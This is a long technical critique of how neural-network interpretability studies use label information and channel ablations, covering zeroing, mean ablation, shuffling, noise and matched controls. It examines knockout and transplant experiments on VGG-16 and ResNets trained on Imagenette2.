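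Liardi and colleagues trace this objection to early criticism of the measure, and *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) offers a geometric replacement. The original definition has some merit, though. If the four labels are just A, B, C and D, with no colours or shapes attached, then on any image each channel rules out two labels, and one of those is ruled out by both channels. For a red square, both channels exclude the blue circle. The disagreement is about whether this overlap should count as shared information.

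One proposed fix is the identity axiom, which requires two variables' redundancy about a copy of both to equal the mutual information between them. For the colour and shape channels, that is zero. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no measure can satisfy this axiom together with Williams and Beer's own axioms and keep every part non-negative. The conflict first appears with three variables, for example two independent bits and their XOR, with a target that copies all three. The target's entropy is only 2 bits, because any two of the variables determine the third. Each variable's one bit is also available from the other two together, which makes three separate one-bit parts. These total 3 bits, more than the target's entropy, so some other part must be −1 bit or less.

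Giving up the identity axiom does not remove the difficulty. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can extend three properties of ordinary mutual information together to redundant information. These are non-negativity, invariance when outcomes are renamed, and a chain rule, by which information about a pair of targets equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) traces the problem to the basic assumption that the parts add up to the whole, which it finds incompatible with synergy among three variables. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus.

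Safaai and colleagues measured two channels' redundancy about the margin as the smaller of the amounts of information each carries about it. This is quick to compute but ignores how the channels relate to each other, so two statistically independent channels with 0.2 nats each count as sharing 0.2 nats. In their trained networks, the measure ranked channels almost exactly as task information did, and its correlation with actual overlap between channels was only about 0.05. They therefore treat redundancy about a target and replaceability within a layer as different properties. The identical channels with the −1.5 readout support this distinction, because all of their label information is redundant but the network, with its weights frozen, can replace neither channel.

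Even with an agreed definition, nobody could decompose the information in a whole layer. The information that three channels carry about a label splits into 18 parts, and for four channels it splits into 166. For eight channels the number exceeds $5\times10^{22}$, and VGG-16 has layers of 512 channels.

### Information given the other channels

Conditional information avoids the dispute, since it needs no definition of redundancy. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning a channel's activation when all the other channels in the layer are already known:

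$$I(C;Y\mid \text{rest})=H(Y\mid \text{rest})-H(Y\mid C,\text{rest}).$$

With two channels, it equals the channel's unique information plus the synergy. It therefore fixes both problems with single-channel values, at least in principle, by dropping what other channels duplicate and including what the channel adds in combination. The results for the small networks are:

| Channel | Label information | Conditional information | Accuracy before and after zeroing |
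|---|---|---|---|
| Either identical channel | 0.693 | 0 | 100% → 100% |
| Either XOR channel | 0 | 0.693 | 100% → 50% |
| $C_3$, ignored | 0.693 | 0.325 | 90% → 90% |
| $C_1$ beside $C_3$ | 0.368 | 0 | 90% → 50% |
| $C_4$, constant | 0 | 0 | 100% → 50% |

Conditional information correctly predicts necessity in the first two rows but not in the other three. $C_3$ has 0.325 nats because it determines the label in the 10% of images where $C_1$ is wrong. A positive value shows that the other channels don't contain everything this channel reveals about the label. It doesn't show that the network uses this extra information, because the calculation, like the one for label information, leaves out the outgoing weights. Conversely, an ideal decoder of the layer would not need $C_1$, because $C_3$ predicts the label better, but the actual network depends entirely on $C_1$.

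Conditional information has an exact meaning if the later layers can change. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the network gives the correct label. The lowest cross-entropy that any readout of a set of channels can reach is the label's entropy given those channels. So $I(C;Y\mid\text{rest})$ is how much this minimum rises when channel $C$ is removed, assuming no limits on the readout or its retraining. A knockout with frozen weights can raise the loss by far more or far less than this.

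Hintze and Adami tried to account for the readout by including the network's answer in their measure. This measure, relay information, is the information that a set of hidden units shares with both the label and the answer, given the state of the remaining units. They tested it on networks with 20 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits. Relay information explained at least 45% of the variance in knockout damage in a normally trained network, and at least 75% in a network they assembled from ten two-unit specialists.

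That is a fairly good result for small networks, but relay information can still be zero for a necessary channel. In the network with the ignored channel, it is correctly zero for $C_3$, because $C_1$ already determines the answer. But it is also zero for $C_1$, because $C_3$ already determines the label, even though zeroing $C_1$ lowers accuracy by 40 points.

### Information mass is not a share of the layer's information

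In their knockouts, Issitt and colleagues removed the most informative channels until they had removed 30%, 50% or 70% of a layer's information mass. These are percentages of the sum of the single-channel values, which can be very different from the information in the layer. For two channels, the equations above give

$$I(C_1;Y)+I(C_2;Y)-I(C_1,C_2;Y)=R-S.$$

The two identical channels' information sums to 1.386 nats, twice the label's entropy, while the layer as a whole has 0.693 nats. Each channel therefore has 50% of the information mass but all of the layer's information. With ten identical channels, removing nine would remove 90% of the mass and none of the layer's information.

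Synergy has the opposite effect and can make a channel necessary even when that channel alone carries no information about the label. If we add to the XOR pair a weak channel that agrees with the label 60% of the time (0.020 nats), the weak channel has 100% of the information mass, because neither XOR channel is informative on its own. Removing one XOR channel then removes 0% of the mass but 97% of the layer's information.

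In real layers, the sum is probably much too large. If 512 channels averaged only 0.05 nats each, they would sum to 25.6 nats, about eleven times the entropy of ten equally common labels, so most of the mass would come from counting the same information repeatedly. The amount of repetition can differ between layers and networks, so removing 30% of the mass may remove much of one layer's label information and almost none of another's. Issitt and colleagues compared small sets of non-overlapping channels with overlapping sets of the same mass, and the two kinds responded differently to removal.

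The same problem affects their conclusion that a small subset of channels carries nearly all of the dependence on the label. Even if it does, the remaining channels may carry nearly all of it too, just as each of the two identical channels carries all of the pair's dependence on the label.

### What would make label information a guide to necessity

A channel's label information doesn't by itself show whether the channel is necessary or dispensable. Inferring necessity from label information requires assuming that the channels overlap little and work mostly separately, and that later layers rely on each channel roughly in proportion to its label information. For knockouts, it also requires assuming that zero is a harmless replacement value.

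Training pushes later layers to use informative channels, so a network that still makes mistakes is unlikely to contain a channel that perfectly copies the label but has no influence on the answer. Ordinary training does not similarly discourage duplicate channels, because a second copy does not raise the loss. Overlap between channels is therefore probably the most common reason an informative channel is unnecessary.

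Overlap also makes the result depend on how many channels the experimenter removes at once. Duplicates have the same label information, so they rank next to each other, and removing every channel above a cut-off tends to remove them together, whereas removing one channel at a time leaves its duplicates in place. Issitt and colleagues could therefore find that a set of high-information channels is necessary, and Safaai and colleagues could find that relevance only weakly predicts whether the network needs a single channel, even if both had studied the same network.

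## What zeroing, averaging, shuffling and noise each remove

Issitt and colleagues cite knockouts, shuffles and perturbations together as evidence that a network needs its most informative channels. In their main text, they describe the knockouts but give no procedure for the shuffles, and "shuffle" can refer to several operations. Each intervention removes something different from a channel, so how to interpret a drop in accuracy depends on which one was used.

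In the formulas below, $a_i$ is a channel's activation on image $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the dataset, and $\tilde a_i$ is the value that replaces $a_i$. The size of the disturbance is the root mean square of $\tilde a_i-a_i$.

### Zero and the average

A knockout sets $\tilde a_i=0$, and mean ablation sets $\tilde a_i=\mu$. Either way every image gets the same value, so the channel no longer reveals anything about the image. Mean ablation keeps the channel's usual level, but zeroing removes that as well. The sizes of the two disturbances are

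$$\text{zeroing: }\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{mean ablation: }\sigma.$$

A drop after zeroing shows that the network needs the channel's level, its variation or both (for the constant channel in the previous section, only the level matters). A drop after mean ablation suggests that the network needs the variation, unless the average itself disrupts later layers. This can happen when a channel never takes its average value, for example because it is always either 0 or 4. Amjad and colleagues zeroed their units, but in a few cases found their networks slightly more robust when they replaced the units' outputs with the training-set mean instead.

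A feature map can also be averaged in two ways. Replacing every position with a single average removes the spatial layout, whereas replacing each position with its own average across images keeps any layout that most images share, such as stronger responses near the centre.

### Zeroing with the survivors rescaled

Zeroing channels also shrinks the layer's total activation. Issitt and colleagues therefore ran a second, energy-preserving version, in which they multiplied the surviving channels by a common factor to restore the layer's original norm (the square root of its summed squared activations):

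$$\tilde a_j = a_j\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert}{\lVert a_{\text{surviving}}\rVert}.$$

Here $j$ runs over the surviving channels. Suppose three channels hold 6, 2 and 3, so the norm is 7. Zeroing the 6 leaves a norm of 3.61, so the rescaling factor is 1.94, which raises the other two to 3.88 and 5.82. Rescaling restores the norm to 7 but leaves the layer further from its original state, at a distance of 6.89 rather than the 6 produced by zeroing alone.

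Rescaling the remaining channels after zeroing keeps their proportions and removes everything specific to the zeroed channels. Any drop in performance then can't come from a smaller norm. However, the test is weaker than it looks, because convolution, ReLU, max pooling and the final weighted sum all scale with their input. In a plain network without biases, multiplying a whole layer by 1.94 would multiply every label's score by 1.94 and leave the answer the same. Zeroing with and without rescaling can give different answers only because of biases, the shifts in batch normalisation, or skip connections that bypass the rescaled layer. The similar results that Issitt and colleagues report for both versions are therefore roughly what one would expect, whatever the removed channels contained.

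### Another image's activations

A shuffle across images replaces the channel's map for image $i$ with its map for another randomly assigned image, $\tilde a_i=a_{\pi(i)}$, where $\pi$ is a random reordering of the images. Every map still appears once, so the channel keeps its average, its spread and its typical spatial patterns. The shuffle destroys the channel's link to the label and to the other channels' activations on the same image.

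Shuffling disturbs a channel by $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the channel's standard deviation, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the corresponding result for the inputs of a linear regression. Permuting an input with coefficient $\beta$ raises the summed squared error by $2\beta^2\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2$ on average, twice the increase from replacing that input with its mean.

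Two channels show how much the choice of intervention matters. One is sparse, with an activation of 4 on 10% of images and 0 on the rest. The other is dense, with a mean activation of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Sparse channel | Dense channel |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| Standard deviation | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Change from zeroing | 1.26 | 4.03 |
| Change from mean ablation | 1.20 | 0.50 |
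| Change from shuffling | 1.70 | 0.71 |

Zeroing changes the dense channel about three times as much as the sparse one, while mean ablation and shuffling change the sparse channel more than twice as much as the dense one. About 98% of the squared change from zeroing the dense channel comes from removing its average, which is the same for every image and so carries no label information. Zeroing therefore exaggerates the dense channel's importance, at least if damage grows with the size of the change.

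The interventions also affect different images. Suppose there are 1,000 images in ten equal classes, and the sparse channel is 4 for all 100 dogs and 0 for every other image. The network predicts "dog" exactly when the channel is 4, and otherwise classifies the other nine classes correctly. Zeroing the channel makes the network misclassify all 100 dogs, which lowers accuracy by 10 points. Shuffling gives about 90 dogs a 0 and about 90 other images a 4, so accuracy falls by about 18 points, and half of that drop comes from other images being misclassified as dogs.

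### Shuffling channels together or separately

An experimenter can shuffle a group of channels across images using one reordering for the whole group or a separate one for each channel. A shared reordering gives each image the group's activations from one other image, so relations between channels in the group survive. Separate reorderings also destroy those relations.

Shuffling duplicate channels separately does less damage than shuffling them with a shared reordering. Take $k$ identical channels that each contribute to a score with weight $w$. A shared reordering changes the score by $\sqrt2\,kw\sigma$ because the channels' changes add up, while separate reorderings change it by only $\sqrt{2k}\,w\sigma$ because the changes partly cancel. For 100 duplicates, the shared shuffle changes the score ten times as much. The order reverses for two identical channels with opposite weights, because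 a shared shuffle leaves their difference at zero while separate shuffles don't.

A drop after a shared shuffle shows that the network relies on the group's channel values matching the image. After separate shuffles, some of the drop may come from combinations of channel values within the group that never occur in a real image.

### Rearranged positions

A positional shuffle leaves each map with its own image and reorders the positions inside it:

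$$\tilde a_i(u)=a_i(\tau(u)).$$

Shuffling the values within a channel's map removes their spatial arrangement but keeps the values themselves. A drop in accuracy shows that later layers use the arrangement, as a convolution that detects edges or corners would.

Just before global average pooling, this intervention does nothing at all. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so for a map with $P$ positions

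$$\frac1P\sum_u a_i(\tau(u))=\frac1P\sum_u a_i(u).$$

Shuffling the positions in the map (0, 0.5, 2, 0) leaves its average at 0.625. If the later layers use only that average, accuracy stays exactly the same even when the channel is indispensable, so unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the network can do without it. Shuffling can change VGG-16's output because its fully connected layers have a separate weight for each position.

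In any layer, shuffling a channel's values across positions also leaves its estimated label information unchanged, because Issitt and colleagues estimate it from averages over positions. Any drop in accuracy would therefore come from something their ranking does not measure.

### Added noise

Adding noise gives $\tilde a_i=a_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and a standard deviation $s$ that the experimenter sets, the same for every channel. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) classes noise as a partial ablation because some of the original activation remains. Zeroing, mean ablation and shuffling across images are total ablations, because the replacement does not depend on the image.

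The same amount of noise can remove different amounts of information from different channels. With $s=0.5$, a threshold at 2 still separates the sparse channel's zeros from its fours almost perfectly, since both values are four noise standard deviations from the threshold. In the dense channel, the noise is as large as the channel's own variation, and the correlation between old and new activations falls to 0.71. Setting the noise in proportion to each channel's $\sigma$ would make the information losses more comparable, but the perturbations would then differ in size.

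If each position of a 7-by-7 map gets independent noise, average pooling over the 49 positions reduces the noise's standard deviation sevenfold. A drop in accuracy after adding noise shows that the network is sensitive to a disturbance of that strength. Unchanged accuracy is little evidence that the channel is unnecessary, because the network may still be using the channel's signal despite the noise.

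### Before or after the next operation

At inference, batch normalisation turns an activation $a$ into

$$z=\gamma\,\frac{a-m}{v}+\beta,$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the average and standard deviation from training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. Zeroing the channel before this step gives $z=\beta-\gamma m/v$, which can be far from zero. With $m=-2$, $v=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, it gives 2, and ReLU passes that on. If the activations follow a bell curve, only about 2% of values are normally that high. The supposed knockout has switched the channel on for every image.

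Mean ablation at the same place sets $a=-2$, so $z$ is 0 and the channel is 0 after ReLU. This has the same effect as zeroing the channel after ReLU. Mean ablation after ReLU would instead insert about 0.40, the average of a standard normal distribution with its negative values set to zero.

Shuffling a channel across images gives the same result before or after batch normalisation (with stored averages) and ReLU, because both treat each image separately. The effect of noise depends on where it is added. Much of the noise added before ReLU disappears wherever the activation is well below zero, while noise added after ReLU can produce negative activations, which the next layer never received in training.

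Issitt and colleagues measured ResNet channels at two places in each block, before and after the skip connection is added. Zeroing a channel before the addition leaves the skip connection's value in place, so a drop shows that the network needs that block's contribution. Zeroing it after the addition removes the skip connection's value too, so a drop shows that the network needs what the channel has accumulated over all the blocks so far.

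Adding the skip connection also creates an exception to the rule about pooling. If the block's branch holds (−1, 1) and the skip connection holds (1, 0), their sum is (0, 1), which averages 0.5 after ReLU. Swapping the branch's two values before the addition changes the sum to (2, −1), which averages 1 after ReLU.

### Activations the network never met

Shuffling one channel combines its activation on one image with the other channels' activations on another. Hooker and Mentch object to shuffling a model's inputs in this way. If the inputs include both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status means the model has to make predictions about pregnant men. Those predictions depend on how the model extrapolates to regions where it had no training data, so they are weak evidence of what it does with real cases.

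In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and small neural networks, these two ranked above three uncorrelated inputs with the same true weight, and often above an input whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly, and all the methods gave the same ranking when no inputs were correlated. The distortion therefore requires correlated inputs and a flexible model. In a convolutional network, a layer's channels are usually correlated, and the layers after it usually form a flexible model.

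The small networks of the previous section show how this affects channels. The table gives accuracy after an intervention on $C_1$ alone, starting from 100%:

| | Identical channels, readout −0.5 | Identical channels, readout −1.5 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Shuffling | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Best constant | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Mean ablation is omitted because it puts some logits exactly on the threshold. Shuffling $C_1$ harms both networks with identical channels, even though $C_2$ still determines the label. In the first network, half the images with label 0 receive $C_1=1$, which is enough to change the network's answer. These images combine $C_1=1$ with $C_2=0$, which no real image does.

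Li and Janson divide such damage into deletion, the loss of the activation's information about the image, and spoofing, the effect of false or contradictory information in the replacement. Suppose a network relies on one component to tell two equally common inputs apart. If it handles the loss of that component's information sensibly, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats. If it receives the other input's activation instead, it gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the cross-entropy is infinite.

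A replacement activation does not have to look normal. A unit's activation can usually be predicted almost exactly from the other units in its layer, so nearly any intervention produces a combination that never occurred in training. An unusual value is harmless if later layers respond to it as they would to the original, and a normal value can still cause errors, as when an activation from a dog image is used for a truck image.

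Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb E_X\,\mathcal L\bigl(M(X,a),\,M(X)\bigr).$$

Here $M(X)$ is the network's normal output on input $X$, $M(X,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ is the loss between them. No total ablation can do less damage on average than fixing the component at the best constant. A shuffle in effect draws a random constant for each image, and the average loss over random constants can't be lower than the loss with the best one. In the second network with identical channels, the best constant is 1, which restores full accuracy, whereas zeroing halved it. For the XOR pair, no constant helps, because $C_2$ alone carries no information about the label.

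Li and Janson compared optimal ablation with three standard methods for every attention head and feed-forward block in GPT-2 small, a language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling (using another input's activation). So most of the damage from the three standard methods came from the replacement value, not the loss of information. These shares could be quite different for channels in image classifiers.

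Optimal ablation has a drawback as a test of a frozen network: it is a small step towards retraining. Fixing a channel at a chosen constant amounts to deleting the channel and shifting the next layer's biases to compensate.

Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing the replacement from values that fit the other inputs, or removing the input and training a new model. If one channel exactly duplicates another, the only replacement that fits is the original value, so the channel would rightly count as redundant. But if each channel can be nearly determined from the others, such replacements would hardly change anything, and almost every channel would look unnecessary. Training a new model answers the separate question of what a network could do without the channel.

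Another remedy is dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training so that later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages redundancy, which reduces the damage that ablation is meant to measure. Issitt and colleagues applied dropout only to the first fully connected layer of the VGG-16 in the January study, so it did not prepare the network for missing convolutional channels.

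The objection applies to attributing an accuracy drop to lost label information. The drop is still real, and the channel still counts as functionally necessary.

### Comparison sets of equal number

If removing informative channels does more harm than removing other channels in the same way, the removal method alone cannot explain the difference. Issitt and colleagues compared their knockouts with removing the same number of random or bottom-ranked channels. These controls match the number of channels but not the size of the disturbance. Zeroing ten channels like the dense one above moves the layer's activations by 12.7, while zeroing ten like the sparse one moves them by 4.0. Randomly chosen channels may also duplicate one another less than top-ranked channels do.

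One random set of channels is not enough for comparison, because the effect of zeroing varies from set to set. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, studied a network that generates pictures by removing noise. They showed it images with two patches of the same colour that look different to people because of their surroundings, and measured how differently an internal layer responded to the two patches. Zeroing 140 illusion-sensitive channels, out of 512 in an earlier layer, reduced this difference by 43.8%.

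They then zeroed 500 random sets of 140 channels. The average reduction was 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, and 95% of the sets gave results between a 21.4% increase and a 28.2% reduction. Comparing the selected channels with just one random set could therefore have made their effect look only slightly unusual, or far more unusual than it was. The reported p-value of 0.008 corresponds to about four of the 500 random sets doing as well as the selected one.

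Ranka and Chopra chose the 140 channels on the same 35 images they used for the test, which gave those channels an advantage over the random sets. When they left each image out of the selection in turn and tested on it, the median reduction was 21.8%, half the original figure. Amjad and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking units on validation images and measuring errors on separate test images. Ranka and Chopra also measured a signal inside the denoising model, so their result does not show that the channels matter for the picture the model produces.

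### Comparison disturbances of equal size

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, equalised the size of the disturbance instead. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks, which compare patches of the image with one another, with Mamba blocks, which scan through the patches in order. Mean ablation of a block changes its output by $\Delta=\bar x-x$, where $x$ is the output and $\bar x$ its average. For the control, they permuted the channels of $\Delta$ and added the result to the original output. The disturbance then has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer corresponds to what the block computed. (This is a shuffle of channels within the disturbance, and no image receives another image's activations.)

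In the smallest MambaVision model, tested on 50,000 ImageNet images, the control did almost as much damage as the ablation. Ablating the most sensitive block lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and the control lowered it by 1.29. Averaged over the 12 blocks, the two differed by 0.016 points. So most of the damage from removing one block seems to reflect how fragile the network is at that location.

The control can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only network, real ablation of some layers did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control. The two agreed closely in MambaVision partly because ablation did little damage there, 0.34 points per block on average. The ratio of content-dependent damage to total damage was 0.20 in MambaVision, 0.24 in Swin-T (another attention-only network) and 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

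A control disturbance of the same size as the real one can still differ in direction. Permuting channels can put a large change into a channel that normally varies little, and in DeiT-Small's first layer this control caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that flips the sign of the change in randomly chosen channels, so that each channel keeps its own size of change. This control is weaker because about half the channels still receive exactly the real change. It gave nearly the same result in MambaVision.

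Kousar and Zia also replaced each block's output with its output on another image. This was significantly more harmful than mean ablation for seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less harmful for none. They attribute the greater harm to the disturbance being about $\sqrt2$ times as large.

For groups of blocks, the comparison depends on whether the disturbances are aligned, as it does when channels are shuffled together. Removing all six attention blocks caused a loss of 20.6 points. The loss was 4.2 points in controls with a separate permutation for each block, and 7.8 in controls that kept the disturbances aligned by using the same permutation for all the blocks in a stage. Separate permutations would have overstated how much of the damage came from content, but most of the damage remained after subtracting the loss from the stricter control.

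| Control | What it equalises | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Random channels | Number removed | Size of change, overlap within the set |
| Bottom-ranked channels | Number removed | Size of change, overlap, hidden synergy |
| Rescaled survivors | Norm of the layer | Distance and direction moved |
| Permuted disturbance | Size and place of change | Direction, each channel's normal range |
| Flipped signs | Size of change in every channel | Direction, in about half the channels |

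An experimenter could also run this kind of control without whole blocks, by applying the changes from a forty-channel knockout to forty other channels in the same layer. After ReLU, however, zeroing can only lower an activation, so many of the receiving channels would go negative, and that alone might make the control more harmful than the knockout.

A shuffle within classes would avoid negative values. If each image gets the channel's map from another image with the same label, the channel's label information stays the same and only its match with the rest of the image is lost. Comparing this with an ordinary shuffle would show how much of the damage comes from the channel indicating the wrong class.

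## Removing the most informative channels from VGG-16 and ResNets

Issitt and colleagues zeroed the most informative channels of trained networks, and accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of other channels. They conclude that high-information channels encode structure critical to the task and don't merely correlate with the labels. The knockouts are good evidence that the top-ranked channels, as a group, matter more than the others. They are weaker evidence that these channels matter more because of their label information. The main text also gives no numbers for several of the results.

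### Knockouts by information mass

Issitt and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 from scratch on Imagenette2, whose ten classes are tench, English springer spaniels, cassette players, chain saws, churches, French horns, garbage trucks, gas pumps, golf balls and parachutes. In a separate comparison of training methods, an ordinary VGG-16 reached 79.4% accuracy on the validation images, so the VGG-16 networks in the knockout experiments probably had about that accuracy before any channels were removed.

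That comparison also included a VGG-16 trained with an extra loss term meant to reward dependence between each layer's averaged channels and the labels. It reached 86.4%, but it is hard to see how the extra term could have added seven points. The reported settings multiply each layer's term by 0.00001, so all 13 layers together change the loss by less than 0.0002, while guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3. The result is therefore weak evidence that more label information in the channels improves accuracy. The main text reports no knockouts on this network.

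Issitt and colleagues knocked out the top-ranked channels in each layer until they had removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the information mass, with and without rescaling the surviving channels. As controls, they knocked out random and bottom-ranked sets of the same size. All results are averages over five seeds.

In all three architectures and at all three levels, zeroing the top-ranked channels lowered accuracy the most. Zeroing random or bottom-ranked channels lowered it far less, and rescaling made little difference. Issitt and colleagues plot these results but give no percentages in the text, so readers can't tell from the text whether removing 30% of the mass lowered accuracy by 5 points or 50.

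The text also omits how much the damage varied across the random sets. If "five seeds" means five random sets in one network, a top-ranked set that was no different from the others would still do the most damage one time in six. Chance is unlikely to explain a large gap that appears in three architectures, but the spread would show how unusual the top-ranked sets are.

### How many channels the knockouts removed

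The main text doesn't say how many channels it took to reach 30%, 50% or 70% of the mass. The number depends on how unequally a layer's channels share the information, and also on the upward bias of the histogram estimator. Take the earlier example of a 512-channel layer in which 51 channels carry 0.2 nats each and the other 461 carry 0.01. A bias of 0.022 nats per channel changes the size of the knockout as follows:

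| Information mass removed | Channels removed, true values | Channels removed, with the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 | 36 |
| 50% | 38 | 105 |
| 70% | 68 | 268 |

At 70%, the bias almost quadruples the number of channels selected, because it inflates every weak channel's share of the mass. The knockout then removes more than half the layer, so a bottom-ranked control of equal size must include 24 of the same channels. Real layers may be quite different, but the example shows that "70% of the mass" could mean a small group of channels or most of the layer.

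It is also unclear whether Issitt and colleagues disrupted one layer at a time or all layers at once. They describe one result for each architecture and mass level, which could be an average over single-layer knockouts or the effect of one knockout throughout the network. Suppose VGG-16 keeps 98% of its accuracy when any one of its 13 convolutional layers is disrupted. If these fractions multiply across layers, it keeps only 77% when all 13 are disrupted. Disrupting early layers also changes the input to later ones, so the channel rankings computed on the intact network may no longer hold in those layers.

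For the ResNets, the main text also doesn't say whether they zeroed the channels before or after the addition of the skip connection.

### The shuffles and perturbations

The abstract mentions shuffles, but the main text gives no results for them. The main text describes six appendices, on residual blocks, class-targeted knockouts, transplants between networks, overlapping sets of channels, information in the weights, and the robustness of the estimator. None of these descriptions mentions shuffling.

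"Perturbations" may refer to the appendix on residual blocks, which varies the strength of the skip connections. According to the main text, that analysis shows skip connections mainly affect how the network combines information and have less effect on which channels carry it. Varying skip strength would not test whether the high-information channels are necessary.

Shuffling the top-ranked channels across images would have been a useful test, because it keeps each channel's average level. Zeroing a channel removes that average, and rescaling the remaining channels does not restore it. If shuffling the top-ranked channels also did much more damage than shuffling others, the missing average could not explain the difference. Without shuffle results, the case for necessity depends on the knockouts.

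### Knockouts aimed at one class

Issitt and colleagues also ranked channels by how informative they are about each class. For each class, they removed the smallest set of channels that held 5%, 10% or 30% of the class-specific mass, then measured accuracy on images of that class. They again used random and low-information sets of the same size as controls, and averaged results over five seeds. The main text gives numbers only for VGG-16.

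Imagenette2 has about 392 validation images per class, so the percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of images:

| Class-specific mass removed | Channels | Fall in class accuracy | Images lost | Fall with controls | Images lost with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6–8 | 1.5–2% | 6–8 | 0.1–0.3% | 0–1 |
| 10% | 14–16 | about 3–4% | 12–16 | minimal | not stated |
| 30%, most dependent classes | not stated | 7–19% | 27–75 | 0.5–1% (random sets) | 2–4 |

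The conversion treats the falls in accuracy as percentage points. If they are instead relative to an initial accuracy of about 80%, the smallest effect is five or six images.

At the lowest level, the network stops recognising about one image for each channel removed. A VGG-16 that recognised 80% of the tench would still recognise about 78% without the 6 to 8 channels most informative about tench. This drop is several times larger than the drop from the controls, but the network can recognise most tench without those channels.

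These are also net figures, since a knockout can correct some mistakes as well as cause new ones. If each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, a result at least as lopsided as six new errors and no corrections would occur about 3% of the time. Nine new errors and three corrections give the same net loss, but a result at least that lopsided would occur about 15% of the time. A net loss of six in one class of one network is therefore weak evidence of an effect. If the same loss recurs in five trained networks, it adds up to 30 to 40 wrong answers per class, and Issitt and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent, so the effect is probably real but small.

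The 30% result is much larger. However, the range of 7 to 19% covers only the most dependent classes, those with the largest falls, so it overstates the effect for a typical class. Even in these classes, the network probably still correctly classifies most of the images it originally got right.

### Whether other classes suffer

Issitt and colleagues also claim that removing a class's specialist channels leaves other classes unaffected, but they evaluated only the targeted class. A knockout changes the network for every image, and a channel that is informative about tench may also help the network recognise golf balls.

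Measuring only the targeted class can also make an important channel look useless. Suppose a channel is zero after ReLU for every tench image and 3 for every other image. It separates tench from the other classes perfectly, so no channel can rank above it for tench. Zeroing it changes nothing for tench images, where it was already zero, so accuracy on tench can't fall. But if the network used the channel to rule out tench, it could now mistake churches and trucks for tench, and measuring only tench accuracy would miss those errors.

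A ten-by-ten table, with each row showing the accuracy of all ten classes after knocking out one class's channels, would settle whether the channels are specialists. If they are, the largest drops should lie on the diagonal, with little change elsewhere. It would also help to know how much the ten sets overlap, since ten sets of seven channels could contain 70 different channels or far fewer.

### What the channel counts imply about "nearly all"

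The channel counts from the class-targeted knockouts are also relevant to the claim that a small subset of channels carries "nearly all" of the dependence on the labels. Reaching 5% of the class-specific mass took 6 to 8 channels, and reaching 10% took 14 to 16. The second 5% therefore took about as many channels as the first, so no handful of channels dominates the top of the ranking.

These counts also set a lower limit on how many channels it takes to reach 90% of the mass. Since the channels are in descending order, no later channel can have a larger share than the average of those already counted. If 14 to 16 channels hold 10%, then reaching 90% takes at least nine times as many, or 126 to 144. That is at least about a quarter of one of VGG-16's widest layers, which have 512 channels. If Issitt and colleagues instead pooled all 4,224 convolutional channels, it is at least about 3%. They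 don't say in the main text which they did, and the true number could be much higher in either case.

This and the modest fall in normalised entropy suggest that "nearly all" is too strong, at least for single layers. The limit applies to class-specific information in VGG-16, so it doesn't directly constrain the overall ranking or the ResNets.

### Moving channels between networks

Issitt and colleagues next copied the most informative channels from one trained network, the donor, into a recipient with the same architecture but a different random seed. In all three architectures, every transplant lowered validation accuracy, and the drop grew with the information mass of the transplanted channels. Transplanting the same number of random or low-information channels lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

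They conclude that a high-information channel works only in the network where it developed. That seems right, but the result would probably be the same however important the channels were, because the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two filters, along with the weights that later layers apply to their outputs, leaves the network's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect two networks trained from different seeds to have similar channels in the same positions.

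Suppose the donor has a church detector in position 1 and a truck detector in position 2, and the recipient has them the other way round. Copying the donor's first filter into the recipient's first position replaces the recipient's truck detector with a second church detector. A high value in position 1 still counts as evidence of a truck in later layers, so the network may now label churches as trucks.

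The transplanted filter probably wouldn't even detect churches any more. Beyond the first layer, a filter's weights apply to particular channels in the previous layer, and the recipient network has those channels in a different order too. Only first-layer filters receive the same kind of input in both networks, because the colour channels are always in the same order.

If Issitt and colleagues put the transplanted filters in the same positions they had occupied in the donor, the filters overwrote a more or less arbitrary selection of the recipient's channels, whichever donor filters were chosen. In that case, it is unsurprising that informative and uninformative transplants did similar harm. A better experiment would first pair donor and recipient channels that respond similarly to the same images, then reorder the donor's channels to match the recipient's before copying any.

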